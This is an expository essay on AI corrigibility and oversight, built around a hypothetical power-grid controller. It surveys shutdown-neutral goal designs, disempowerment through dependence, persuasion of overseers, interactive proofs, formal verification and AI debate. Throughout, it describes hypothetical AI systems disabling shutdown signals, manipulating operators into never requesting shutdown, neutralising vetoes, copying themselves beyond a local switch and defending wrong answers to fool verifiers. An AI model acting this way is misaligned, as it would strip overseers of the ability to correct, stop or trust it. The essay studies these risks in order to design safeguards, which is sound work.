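Elliott Thornley, a philosopher and co-author of the *ShutdownMod* study, proposes a system that has preferences only between futures of the same length. It would prefer a well-run eight-hour shift to a badly run one, but would have no preference between an eight-hour shift and a four-hour one, so it would have no reason to give anything up for more time. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents on this principle in simple games where they collected coins and could press a button to postpone the end. The agents learnt to choose between short and long games almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either.

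Thorstad objects that Thornley's ideal agent performs worse than an ordinary one. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, Thornley's agent collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. A grid system of this kind might neglect the maintenance that keeps it running. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, adds that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty when it plans for the longer future. It could therefore prepare for that future even if doing so worsens the far likelier one in which it stops.

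Hudson's own design lets the system refuse any correction without penalty, so the system has no reason to prevent the request from arriving. The design scores each action as if the system were going to refuse all corrections, and adds a small bonus for accepting them.

Suppose a robot scores 10 by going straight to its target and refusing shutdown, 8 by first detouring to disable the shutdown signal, and 5 on average by going straight there and accepting shutdown. Under the new scoring, the direct route earns 10 whether or not the robot accepts shutdown, and accepting also earns the bonus. The robot therefore does best by taking the direct route and accepting shutdown if the request comes.

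Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal that doesn't value the system's own persistence for its own sake, with no loss of performance before a correction arrives. The proof covers corrections sent through designated channels. It does not rule out the system blocking them when doing so doesn't set back its goal, so Hudson advises designers to make sure any interference sets the goal back at least slightly. That may be difficult if a persuasive system can block a correction by adding one sentence to a report it had to write anyway. Hudson tested the idea in simple games and by changing the instructions given to language models. Neither test shows that training would reliably give a large model this kind of goal.

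Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the ordinary goal but ranks it below four safety values, in descending order: deference to the human, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness and avoiding irreversible effects. The weights on the goal and the values are far enough apart that no success at the task can compensate for violating the safety values. If training reproduces the values only approximately, the probability of a violation stays below a bound that grows with the size of the errors.

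On the grid, the basic version of Nayebi's design would again leave the operator with 2,000 approvals in a shift, because the system waits for human approval whenever it can. The truthfulness rule requires every statement to be true but doesn't require a full account, so the system could still mislead the operator by choosing which facts to report. The guarantee that people benefit overall assumes that the human is vigilant and that stopping is safe. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary system modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility, though auditors can still certify behaviour over a limited period.

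*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores a more radical proposal, in which the system's main goal is to be switched off. The system sits inside two barriers, with its off switch between them. The inner barrier is deliberately weak. A system that can't get through it pursues its second goal, to be useful, while one capable enough to be dangerous breaks through and switches itself off. For example, the designers could set up a public website that shuts the system down when anyone visits it. A system that gained free access to the internet, or learnt to manipulate people into visiting websites, would then use that ability to stop itself.

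The designers would have to foresee every dangerous ability and make sure the system could easily use each one to switch itself off. A system whose goal is to be off might also use a destructive method to get there, or launch other AI systems to make sure it stays off. Conitzer also worries that if an expensive system keeps switching itself off, the people running it may strengthen the inner barrier until the system does its work, which would remove the protection.

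### When people cannot afford to stop

Conitzer also imagines that the inner barrier holds for years and people come to depend on the system for their survival. The system then works out how to reach the switch and shuts itself down, as its designers wanted, which is disastrous because people can no longer survive without it.

On the grid, this could happen without any fault in the system. In the first year, stopping the system only wastes some electricity. By the tenth year, the last engineers who could run the network by hand have retired, and the network includes thousands of home batteries that only the system can coordinate. The shutdown button still works, but pressing it would black out the region. The operator would then be right to tolerate faults that would have justified a shutdown in the first year.

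Training could preserve the engineers' skills, but as the system improved, the company would still lose more by stopping it. Suppose running the network by hand is worth 0.3 units per order, and using the system is worth 0.8. By stopping the system, the company would lose 0.5 units per order. If the system improves until it is worth 3 units, and running the network by hand is still worth 0.3, the company would lose 2.7. It would need much stronger evidence of danger before it gave up that much.

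Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a similar process across a whole society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part in cultural life. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less need to keep people satisfied. Each replacement may look sensible to the organisation that makes it, and organisations that keep relying on people may lose to competitors. People could keep their votes and legal rights but lose the economic and political influence that made governments respond to them. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would find it hard to switch off those companies' systems, even if voters wanted it to.

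Their argument does not depend on any AI system seeking power. It is a forecast, and governments could change the outcome, for instance by paying for human fallbacks that no competitive company would maintain. Those fallbacks would become harder to justify each year that nobody used them.

A system might also encourage dependence deliberately, even if it meant well. Aaron Kingsley Clark argues in *The Veto Variable* (2026) that caring about people's welfare would not by itself stop a system from weakening their veto. Suppose the grid system's goal is to maximise the total welfare of a million customers, and it predicts that the operators' mistaken refusals will reduce the welfare it could achieve by 1 per cent. It could neutralise the veto by making itself indispensable or by influencing what the ten operators believe. Even if this ruined all ten operators' lives, the loss would be about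 0.001 per cent of the total, so neutralising the veto would still increase total welfare.

The calculation assumes that the system simply adds up welfare, that only the operators suffer, and that the system sees no value in correction. If the system thinks it may be wrong, the operators' veto helps it achieve its own aim, and Clark accepts that this can reverse the result. The off-switch games rely on the same kind of uncertainty. Clark's argument is about incentives, and Clark acknowledges that people dispute how many systems, if any, hold their goals with that much confidence.

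### Persuading the overseer

A system that can convince its overseer to leave it running has no need to resist shutdown. In published experiments, conversations with AI models have shifted people's views, and in some debate experiments the AI was more persuasive than human opponents.

Unlike a volunteer in a debate experiment, a trained operator has a duty to stop a dangerous machine, instruments to consult and more reason to be suspicious. But the grid system has far more information about the network than the operator does, and thousands of chances to learn which arguments persuade that particular person.

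The operator should sometimes give way because the system is right, but listening to the system's arguments helps only if they succeed far more often against mistaken refusals than against correct ones. Suppose the system may contest each of the operator's 216 refusals, of which 198 are mistaken and 18 are correct. Reversing a mistaken refusal gains the company 1 unit, and reversing a correct one loses it 200. The company gains overall only if the arguments' success rate against mistaken refusals is more than 18 times their success rate against correct ones. If the two rates are equal, a successful argument makes the company worse off on average.

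Persuasion does not require a brilliant argument. *The Law of Stop* describes exercises in which models undermined human oversight, and the evaluators' growing inattention and trust contributed as much as the models' skill. A system that had been right for months could benefit from this trust without making any argument.

Most shutdown experiments would not detect an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown. Biyani and colleagues point out that such an agent would score as fully compliant in their tests. A low rate of resistance is evidence that a system stops when asked, but not that its operator will ask when they should.

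The power company could decide in advance which readings require a shutdown, and prevent the system from communicating with the operator who controls the shutdown button. This would make the operator's choice more independent but less informed. The system might have evidence that a shutdown in the next ten minutes would cut power to a hospital. But if it could send warnings, it might also send a false one, and an operator with no other source of information could not tell whether the warning was true.

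### A veto the system honours, or one it cannot affect

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes the character and values it wants its models to have. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee, correct or shut down AI during the current period of development. Claude may disagree openly and decline to help with something it considers wrong, but it should not resist through deception or sabotage. Anthropic wants this commitment to hold even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning.

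A veto of this kind works because the system complies with it. If the system is really disposed to comply, greater capability need not weaken that disposition and could make it more useful. Unlike a physical barrier, a very capable grid system disposed to preserve the operator's control could report a broken stop button, warn that the engineers were losing their skills, and present the case against its own orders.

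But people have to know that a system's disposition to accept correction is real, and good behaviour can't fully establish this. A system that is waiting until it can safely refuse may behave in every test just like one that accepts correction. Biyani and colleagues measured how models respond when they have a task to finish, and say that models pursuing misaligned goals acquired in training might resist more. Telling the two kinds of system apart gets harder as the capability gap grows, because a more capable system is also better at recognising a test.

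The alternative is a veto that works through means the system can't affect. The power company could install a physical switch that cuts the system's connection to the breakers and returns them to simple local controls. The switch would work even if stopping conflicted with the system's goals, and it would be easy to understand. Conitzer draws the same distinction more generally, between motivational control, which shapes what a system tries to do, and capability control, which limits what it can do.

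Soares and colleagues warn against relying on capability control to restrain a system that has an incentive to resist, since a system smarter than its makers might get around limits that look solid to them. The warning applies more to some capability gaps than to others. An automatic switch can match the system's speed and can't be talked out of operating. Better judgement is harder to guard against, because the system may find a route its makers missed, such as running a copy on another company's computers, where the local switch would not reach it.

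The external veto therefore works only where people control everything the system needs to act. That is plausible for a system that runs in one building and affects the world through 300 breakers. It is much harder for a system that writes software for thousands of companies, has access to the internet and talks to millions of people. As the system becomes more capable, its makers can be less sure that they have closed every route around the veto, because more of the routes that matter are ones only the system would think of.

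An external veto also depends on people if someone must decide to use it. The company could reduce this weakness by making the breakers reject the system's orders after midnight each night unless an operator renews its authority. The system would then stop if the operator did nothing. But it could still persuade the operator to renew, and after a few hundred uneventful nights the operator might renew out of habit. If the company can no longer run the network by hand, the operator will renew even with serious doubts.

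## Can a person verify work that they could not have produced?

The operator who renews the grid system's authority out of habit has no evidence about that night's orders. A verification criterion would provide some if people can check work they could not have done themselves, which is possible for certain kinds of work.

Few people could work out in their heads which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,633, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 × 97 does. Similarly, suppose a storm has damaged a power grid and the AI system must decide which of the grid's 300 breakers to close. There are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, and an engineer might never find one that supplies every district without overloading a line. Once the system proposes a combination, the engineer only has to calculate the load on each line and compare it with the line's rating.

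The engineer would find it much harder to check the system's answer if it reported that no combination works. A list of failed attempts would not prove this unless it covered every combination, and nobody could try them all.

A check is sound if it rarely accepts false claims, and complete if it usually accepts true ones. It must be both to be useful, because an engineer could achieve perfect soundness by rejecting every report, or perfect completeness by accepting every report.

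### A weak verifier and a powerful prover

A verifier who can ask questions can reliably check some claims that have no short proof. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover with unlimited computing power and decides whether to accept its claim.

Suppose the grid system claims that two recordings of a transformer's hum are different, though they sound identical to the operator. The operator tosses a coin out of the system's sight to choose a recording, plays it and asks which it was. If the recordings differ and the system can tell them apart, it answers correctly every time. If they are the same, the system has to guess, however intelligent it is, and its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

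After ten correct answers, the operator still can't hear any difference between the two transformers but has good grounds for believing that there is one. The operator hasn't learnt whether either transformer is failing, because the questions tested only whether the two sound different.

The theory guarantees soundness against every prover strategy. The verifier does not have to assume that the prover is honest or know how capable it is, which makes the idea attractive when an AI system is more capable than its overseer. Completeness depends more on the prover, which must be able and willing to answer properly. If it refuses, the verifier rejects the claim even if it is true.

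In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs cover exactly those claims that a computer could settle using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length, however long the calculation takes. These include the claim that no combination of breakers works, and claims about which player can force a win in many board games. In principle, a modest computer could therefore check an answer that it could never have calculated.

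The claim must still be exact and have a definite answer, as in "This combination overloads no line." A claim such as "This plan treats the villages fairly" meets that requirement only if someone first defines fairness precisely enough to calculate it.

### Errors that spread and errors that hide

In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published a test that shows where a weak verifier's advantage comes from. The test checks the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. The standard method of multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes a billion multiplications.

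Suppose an AI system reports that the product of matrices A and B is C. The verifier tosses a coin for each entry in a column of numbers *t*, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails. They multiply B by *t*, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times *t*. If C is correct, the two columns match. Each check takes only about three million multiplications, because multiplying a matrix by a column is much less work than multiplying it by another matrix.

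For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI reports 51 instead of 50. There are four possible columns:

| Random column *t* | A times (B times *t*) | C times *t* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
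| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

The same holds for matrices of any size. Suppose the reported product is wrong in row *j* and column *k*. Whatever the other coin tosses were, changing the *k*th toss from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two answers in row *j*. The gap can't be zero for both values of the toss, so at least one of them exposes the error. A wrong product therefore passes each check with probability at most 1/2, and passes five with probability at most 1/32, or about 3 per cent. Five checks of the large matrices take about 15 million multiplications instead of a billion.

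Suppose an AI system draws up a conference schedule that has to meet 20 requirements, such as not putting one speaker in two rooms at once, and the schedule breaks exactly one of them. An organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 1/20 chance of finding the broken one. If the organiser keeps picking at random from all 20, the chance of missing it in *n* checks is (19/20)^*n*, which first falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 59. Checking all 20 once would take less work and would be certain to find it. Even an organiser who never repeated a check would need 19 checks to bring the risk of missing it down to 5 per cent.

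Random checking saves work only when an error affects many of the possible checks. A single wrong number in the matrix product changes the result of half of them, while the conflict in the schedule changes only one in 20.

Mathematicians can sometimes rewrite information so that one hidden error shows up in many places. For example, they can encode a list of 20 numbers as a curve (a polynomial of degree at most 19). If someone changes one number, the new curve meets the old one at no more than 19 points, so a verifier who compares them at a point chosen at random from a million will almost certainly find a difference. Shamir's proof uses this technique to rewrite each stage of a long calculation so that a false answer is wrong at almost every point.

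The technique works for calculations because exact rules connect each step to the next. It would not have helped the council that approved a plan that cut off the same village every winter. Nobody had thought to ask about that consequence, and no known encoding would make such a fault visible throughout the plan.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces the classical theory's error-free verification algorithm with a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The prover is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The person questions the LLM about a fixed claim and checks its answers, up to a limit that reflects the person's time and attention. They accept the claim once enough checks have passed, and reject it if any check fails or if they reach the limit first.

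Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check. For Freivalds' test, *q* is 1/2. Let *c* be the lowest probability that the person performs a check correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake, so it passes one check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by this probability after each pass, so the score rises. They accept when it reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that they are willing to run. Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds:

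- False claims: the probability of ever accepting one is at most δ, whatever strategy the LLM uses.
- True claims: the probability of accepting one is at least the product, over all the checks needed, of *a* × *c*, where *a* is the lowest probability that an honest LLM gives an adequate answer.

The first bound holds because the score does not rise on average if the claim is false. It may double after a pass, but it drops to zero after a failure. A score that starts at 1 and does not rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. The bound holds even if the LLM adapts its answers to everything the person has asked. Neither bound assumes that the checks are independent.

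Suppose a person performs each check correctly 97 per cent of the time, always gets usable answers and tolerates a 5 per cent risk of being fooled. For the matrix product, each pass multiplies the score by about 1.94, so five passes raise it above 20. A wrong product passes all five checks at most 3.6 per cent of the time. The person performs all five checks correctly 86 per cent of the time, and so accepts at least that share of correct products.

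More checks make a false claim less likely to get through, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake. If the schedule's organiser made 59 random checks, they would get all of them right only 17 per cent of the time. Because a pass from a fallible checker is slightly weaker evidence, they would actually need 61 checks, which lowers the figure to 16 per cent. The theory would then protect the organiser from bad schedules, but they could count on accepting fewer than one good schedule in six.

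This guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes every slip leads to a rejection. Many slips would do no harm, and a sensible organiser would repeat a failed check before rejecting a schedule. But that would change the procedure, so the bounds would need a new proof.

People also want to follow up whatever looks suspicious, and an LLM could use its answers to steer them away from an error. Zhang and colleagues allow follow-up questions as long as a fixed share of checks remains random, but they count only the random checks as evidence. This requires many more checks when errors are hidden. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a checker who is right 90 per cent of the time, the organiser needs 332 checks if all are random, and 1,663 if only a fifth are.

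Dividing a task into small checks helps when one person cannot reliably do the whole task. Zhang and colleagues compare a reviewer who multiplies two 20 × 20 matrices directly with one who performs five Freivalds checks with the same total effort. The targets were to accept at most 5 per cent of wrong products and at least 90 per cent of correct ones. Under their assumptions, the direct method could accept a wrong product 6.2 per cent of the time and the five checks 3.3 per cent. Five is the only number of checks that meets both targets, because four would accept too many wrong products and six would reject too many correct ones. If direct multiplication is assumed to be half as difficult for the reviewer, the direct method also meets both targets.

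The figure for human reliability is the weakest part of the argument. It must hold in every situation the LLM could create, including one where it presents accurate answers so awkwardly that the person misreads them, so an average from a laboratory study would not be enough. If a persuasive system reduced the matrix checker's reliability from 97 to 50 per cent without the checker noticing, a wrong product could pass all five checks 24 per cent of the time instead of 3.6 per cent. The guarantee holds whatever strategy the LLM uses to answer questions, but only while the person checks as reliably as the calculation assumes.

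### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one LLM (the prover) defended an answer and another (the verifier) questioned it. They checked whether answers that the prover never changed and the verifier accepted were right more often than the rest.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the answers that the verifier accepted were clearly more likely to be right than the others for two of three pairs of models. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and its smaller model Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, accepted answers were right 93.5 per cent of the time and the others 51.1 per cent. For OpenAI's pair, the figures were 97.6 and 62.8 per cent. For Google's pair, the gap was only 6.6 points, which could have been chance.

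Haiku did worse on 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accepting 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong answers unchanged but only 25 per cent of the right ones. Its score on *h* − *f*, the measure of discrimination used for the grid operator, fell from 0.52 on the first set of questions to −0.07 on this one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, scoring 0.37 on the harder set when it verified answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Haiku may have failed because it lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood.

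In a further test on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer, and it fooled Haiku in 6.1 per cent of runs. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, the rate was 9.1 per cent, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The simulations suggest that asking questions is not enough to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the same verifier can tell them apart well on one set of problems and fail on a harder set. No people took part, so the simulations do not measure how reliably a person checks or how quickly they tire. They also do not test the two bounds, because the verifier chose its own questions, followed no rule about how much evidence was enough, and could accept an answer without asking anything.

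### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid human error in checking a proof by writing it in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. A small core program applies fixed logical rules, so the result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it seems. The program is also fast enough to check proofs that would take people years to read.

About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics papers have a formal version in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A reader who can't follow one of these proofs may still trust that the formal theorem follows from Lean's basic assumptions. They must first confirm that Lean's core program ran without errors, that nobody added assumptions, and that the formal theorem and its definitions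 mean what they appear to mean. The last check needs someone who knows the subject, but there is usually far less to read than in the proof.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite at some point. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented both a written proof and a computer-checkable version in Lean. Scientific American reported that the proof's Lean certificate "all but guarantees its correctness", but a reader cannot assume that the accompanying paper is correct.

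A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two versions do not match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) traces one discrepancy to an estimate in Lemma 8.6 of the written proof. More generally, the Lean code often sets stronger conditions on how fast certain functions may change than the corresponding written results do. The Lean version therefore can't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

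The mismatch probably does not undermine the theorem. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. But mathematicians who want to know why the equations break down will read the paper, and the computer has not checked the paper's argument. The explanation they learn there could be wrong even though they can be confident of the result.

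Readers depend on specialists to check the unformalised results, which make up more than half of the October release. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these results could contain errors. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most to be correct or repairable but thinks some will contain mistakes, possibly serious ones. Nobody yet knows which results those are. A reviewer who samples pages at random will probably miss a mistake such as the sign error that made OpenAI withdraw three papers, just as they would probably miss the conflict in the schedule.

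The share of formalised results could grow quickly. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. If formalising a result takes a fraction of the time needed to find it, a journal or a regulator could refuse to consider any AI-written proof without a Lean version. People could enforce this verification criterion today, even against a system much better at mathematics than they are.

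Lean cannot check some of OpenAI's claims. A formal proof does not show that a result is new or important, or how it was found. Sutherland advises treating OpenAI's account of how the model found its results as unverified until others can run the model and reproduce the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

### The difference between what was proved and what people wanted

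The specification gap is the difference between what someone formally checked and what people wanted. In the Navier–Stokes case, the gap was between a Lean proof and a paper. It matters more when the proof is about a machine that acts on the world.

Formal methods already work well for some software. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) suggests using them to verify that security policies are consistent, that a contract written as software never exposes its owner to more than a stated loss, or that a critical algorithm is correct. These problems are easier to formalise than research mathematics. A commenter on the article says Google and Amazon have used related methods to find bugs for well over a decade.

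The power company could use the same methods to prove that its switching program never sends a line more than its rated load. The proof would hold for every order the program could issue, including those that no operator has time to read. It would not show that the program keeps hospitals supplied, because the theorem includes no requirement about hospitals. The company could add one, and then another about dialysis patients at home, but the proof would still cover only the requirements that somebody thought to write down.

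A proof can make an incomplete specification more dangerous. If the council's plan had come with a Lean proof that no other plan left customers without power for fewer total hours, the proof would have been correct, but the council might have been less inclined to ask which customers would be without power for the hours that remained.

More capable systems are likely to exploit these gaps more. A weak program that has to minimise hours without power may never find the plan that sacrifices the village, while a better one searches further and finds it. This requires only a goal that differs from what people want and enough skill to find the cases where the difference matters, not bad intentions.

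Someone also has to write the specification. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten mathematical problems. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model helped people prepare the papers and then formalised each argument itself. This is efficient, and harmless if a specialist reads the formal theorems. If nobody does, the system has written both the statement and its proof, and the check no longer passes the independence test. The grid company could let the system write the whole proof, but its own engineers should write, or at least understand, the statement being proved.

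### Guarantees about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose extending this approach to AI systems in general through a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and others can check this proof. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

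The grid company would need equations for how electricity flows and how transformers heat up, and a rule that the chance of a regional blackout must stay below one in a million a year. Engineers could then accept a controller whose workings they don't understand, as long as it came with a valid proof that it meets the rule.

The main objection is that the proof covers only the model, and nobody has proved that the model matches the world. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the equations leave out something important, such as how thousands of home batteries behave in a heatwave, in which case the proof puts no limit on the risk of a blackout. So the company can be sure only that the overall risk is below about 1 per cent, which is 10,000 times the figure in the proof. Improving the proof would not help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from possible gaps in the model.

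Testing can reduce this uncertainty but can't remove it. The company could compare the model with years of readings from the grid, but a more capable controller may run the network in ways that nobody has tried, where the old readings are a poor guide. A more cautious model would allow for a range of possible battery behaviour, and the controller would have to be safe across all of it. The controller would probably have to leave more capacity unused, and someone would still have to decide how wide the range should be.

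The programme is therefore most promising where the science is mature and people can measure departures from its models. Electrical engineers understand power lines very well, and a simple device can return the breakers to local control as soon as the readings leave the range the model covers. A system that advises a government or negotiates with people would need a model of how people respond, and no such model is nearly as accurate as the equations for a power line.

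### Does undecidability rule verification out?

Some critics argue that it is mathematically impossible to verify advanced AI. They usually start from Rice's theorem, published in 1953. It shows that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The grid gives a simple version of the proof. Suppose an engineer had a perfect safety checker for controllers. For any program X, the engineer could build a controller that runs X, issues no orders until X finishes, and then cuts power to a hospital. This controller is unsafe exactly when X finishes. The checker could therefore determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

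Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, builds on this result to argue that no method of verification can be sound, complete and fast for every case. Restricting an AI system to finite hardware does not remove the problem. A checker can in principle search every state of one fixed, finite machine, but in the worst case the search would be impractically long, as it would be for the roughly 10^44 positions in chess. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 rules out any general procedure that would work for all possible finite machines.

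Gumbau Mezquita then argues that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a system that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next modification, even if people know that it is safe today. Using a second AI system to check the first, and a third to check the second, would raise the same problem at each level. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

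These theorems limit methods that must work for all programs, but the power company has to approve only one. It can reject every controller that arrives without a valid proof. Some of the rejected controllers will be safe, so the procedure is incomplete, but it will never approve a controller that breaks the specification. The company would reject the engineer's controller that waits for X to finish. It could apply the same policy despite Nayebi's result that no general procedure can judge every system an attacker might have modified.

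Gumbau Mezquita accepts part of this, granting that a checker can establish whether one fixed, finite structure is safe. The paper also discusses proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof that the recipient checks before running the program. It treats such measures as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness. This fairly describes what the power company gives up, but the company may well consider the sacrifice worthwhile.

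The argument about self-modification also covers fewer cases than its conclusion suggests. The theorem assumes that the modification process turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. The company could instead require every new version of the planning software to send its orders through the same limiter, a small proven program that blocks any order above a line's rating. The planner could then change unpredictably every night, and the system would still never overload a line. The theorem does not apply because no permitted modification makes a safe system unsafe in this respect. The guarantee holds as long as the system can't alter or bypass the limiter.

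Interactive proofs offer a partial answer to the problem of hopelessly long searches. Shamir's result shows that a powerful prover could convince a weak verifier of the answer to many of the problems that Gumbau Mezquita calls intractable for a verifier working alone. But the prover would have to carry out the search, and in the worst cases no real AI system could do so either. The method lets people use a system's superior computing power, within the limits of that power.

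The remaining disagreement is mostly about which systems people need. Gumbau Mezquita defines general intelligence to include unrestricted self-modification, and it follows almost from that definition alone that such a system can't be certified. Running a reliable grid doesn't require that kind of generality. But if a company wants an AI system to redesign its own successors, with no limit on what they may become, it can't expect a lasting proof that they will be safe.

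Today's trained AI models are fixed, finite objects, so undecidability theorems don't rule out proofs about them. The main obstacles are that nobody designed these models so that their behaviour could be proved correct, and that nobody can write down a full specification of good behaviour for a system that answers questions about everything.

People can sometimes avoid that trouble by verifying the model's output instead of the model itself. The grid company could ask an untrusted AI system to write a short switching program and a proof that the program never overloads a line. If the proof passes and the engineers agree with the theorem, they can run the program without knowing the AI system's motives or abilities. But if the same system recommends closing the hospital's second supply line to save money, there is no theorem to prove, so the engineers again have to judge its advice.

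## Can AI systems do the checking on behalf of people?

The engineers could ask a second AI system to look for faults in that advice, and a third to check whether the second had missed anything. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight because they are meant to let weaker overseers supervise systems that outperform them. The AI systems do the reading, calculating and arguing, and leave people a question small enough to answer. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, researcher Sam Bowman describes the hope that any answer people rely on will ultimately rest on something a human fully understood.

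### A debate with a small question at the end

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the best-known proposal. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A person decides which system said the most useful true things, and that system wins while the other loses. Both systems learn by playing many such debates.

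Suppose the first system, the proposer, argues that the company can safely close the hospital's second line because the first line can carry the whole load. The second system, the critic, objects that a worn connector limits the first line in hot weather. The proposer replies that a crew replaced the connector in March. The critic answers that the new connector is still in the warehouse. The engineers may be unable to assess the whole plan, but they can check whether the connector is in the warehouse.

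That visit settles the matter only if both systems argued as well as possible, with the proposer using its best defence and the critic raising the worst fault it knew of. A debater that switches to a new argument concedes the old one and loses, so the debate follows a single line of dispute down to something people can check. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and his co-authors call their central claim. They leave the question of where it holds to experiments.

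A question about prime numbers shows how far a dispute can shrink. Suppose the proposer claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, one too many. It must also state how many lie below 500,000. If it gives the correct figure, 41,538, its claim implies 36,961 in the upper half, again one too many, so the critic disputes that half. After about 20 rounds of halving the range, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge tests that number and otherwise only has to add and subtract.

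Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, makes the claim more precise. Suppose a judge sees a question *q*, the proposer's answer *x* and the critic's objection *y*, and let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) equal 1 if the judge sides with the proposer. The proposer is sure to win if there is some *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and lets a judge with modest computing power settle more questions. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can solve the same large class of problems as Shamir's interactive proofs.

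An interactive proof rewrites the problem so that a random check will probably expose an error. In a debate, the critic looks for the error, so the method can work even if the error is in just one place. The conference organiser who needed 19 checks to be fairly sure of finding one broken requirement would need only one if a critic named it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem debate can settle, the number of places the judge must check in the transcript grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size. Squaring the size, say from a thousand items to a million, doubles that limit.

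Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. In their only experiment, which was small, two systems revealed pixels of a handwritten image to a simple image classifier to argue about which digit it showed. After six pixels the classifier was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent without a debate.

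### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A debate can fail to settle a question when the debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The dishonest debater could often build what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither knew where.

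RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, gives a simple example. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is and splits the claim in two: the number has no prime factor below some value, and none between that value and the number itself. The honest debater knows that at least one half is false, but can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, and no one has a practical way to find one. The critic could win the argument about primes below one million only because it could count them.

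A judge might notice that the RSA-2048 argument looks odd. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found no easy way to tell dishonest arguments from honest ones, which were also long and could also fail because of a single bad step.

Suppose the proposer defends closing the hospital's line with an argument of 200 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither system knows which. If the engineers check ten steps at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding no mistake, compared with 100 per cent if the argument were sound. The check therefore gives them almost no evidence about whether the argument is sound. The critic doesn't help either, because it can say there is probably a mistake somewhere whether or not there is one.

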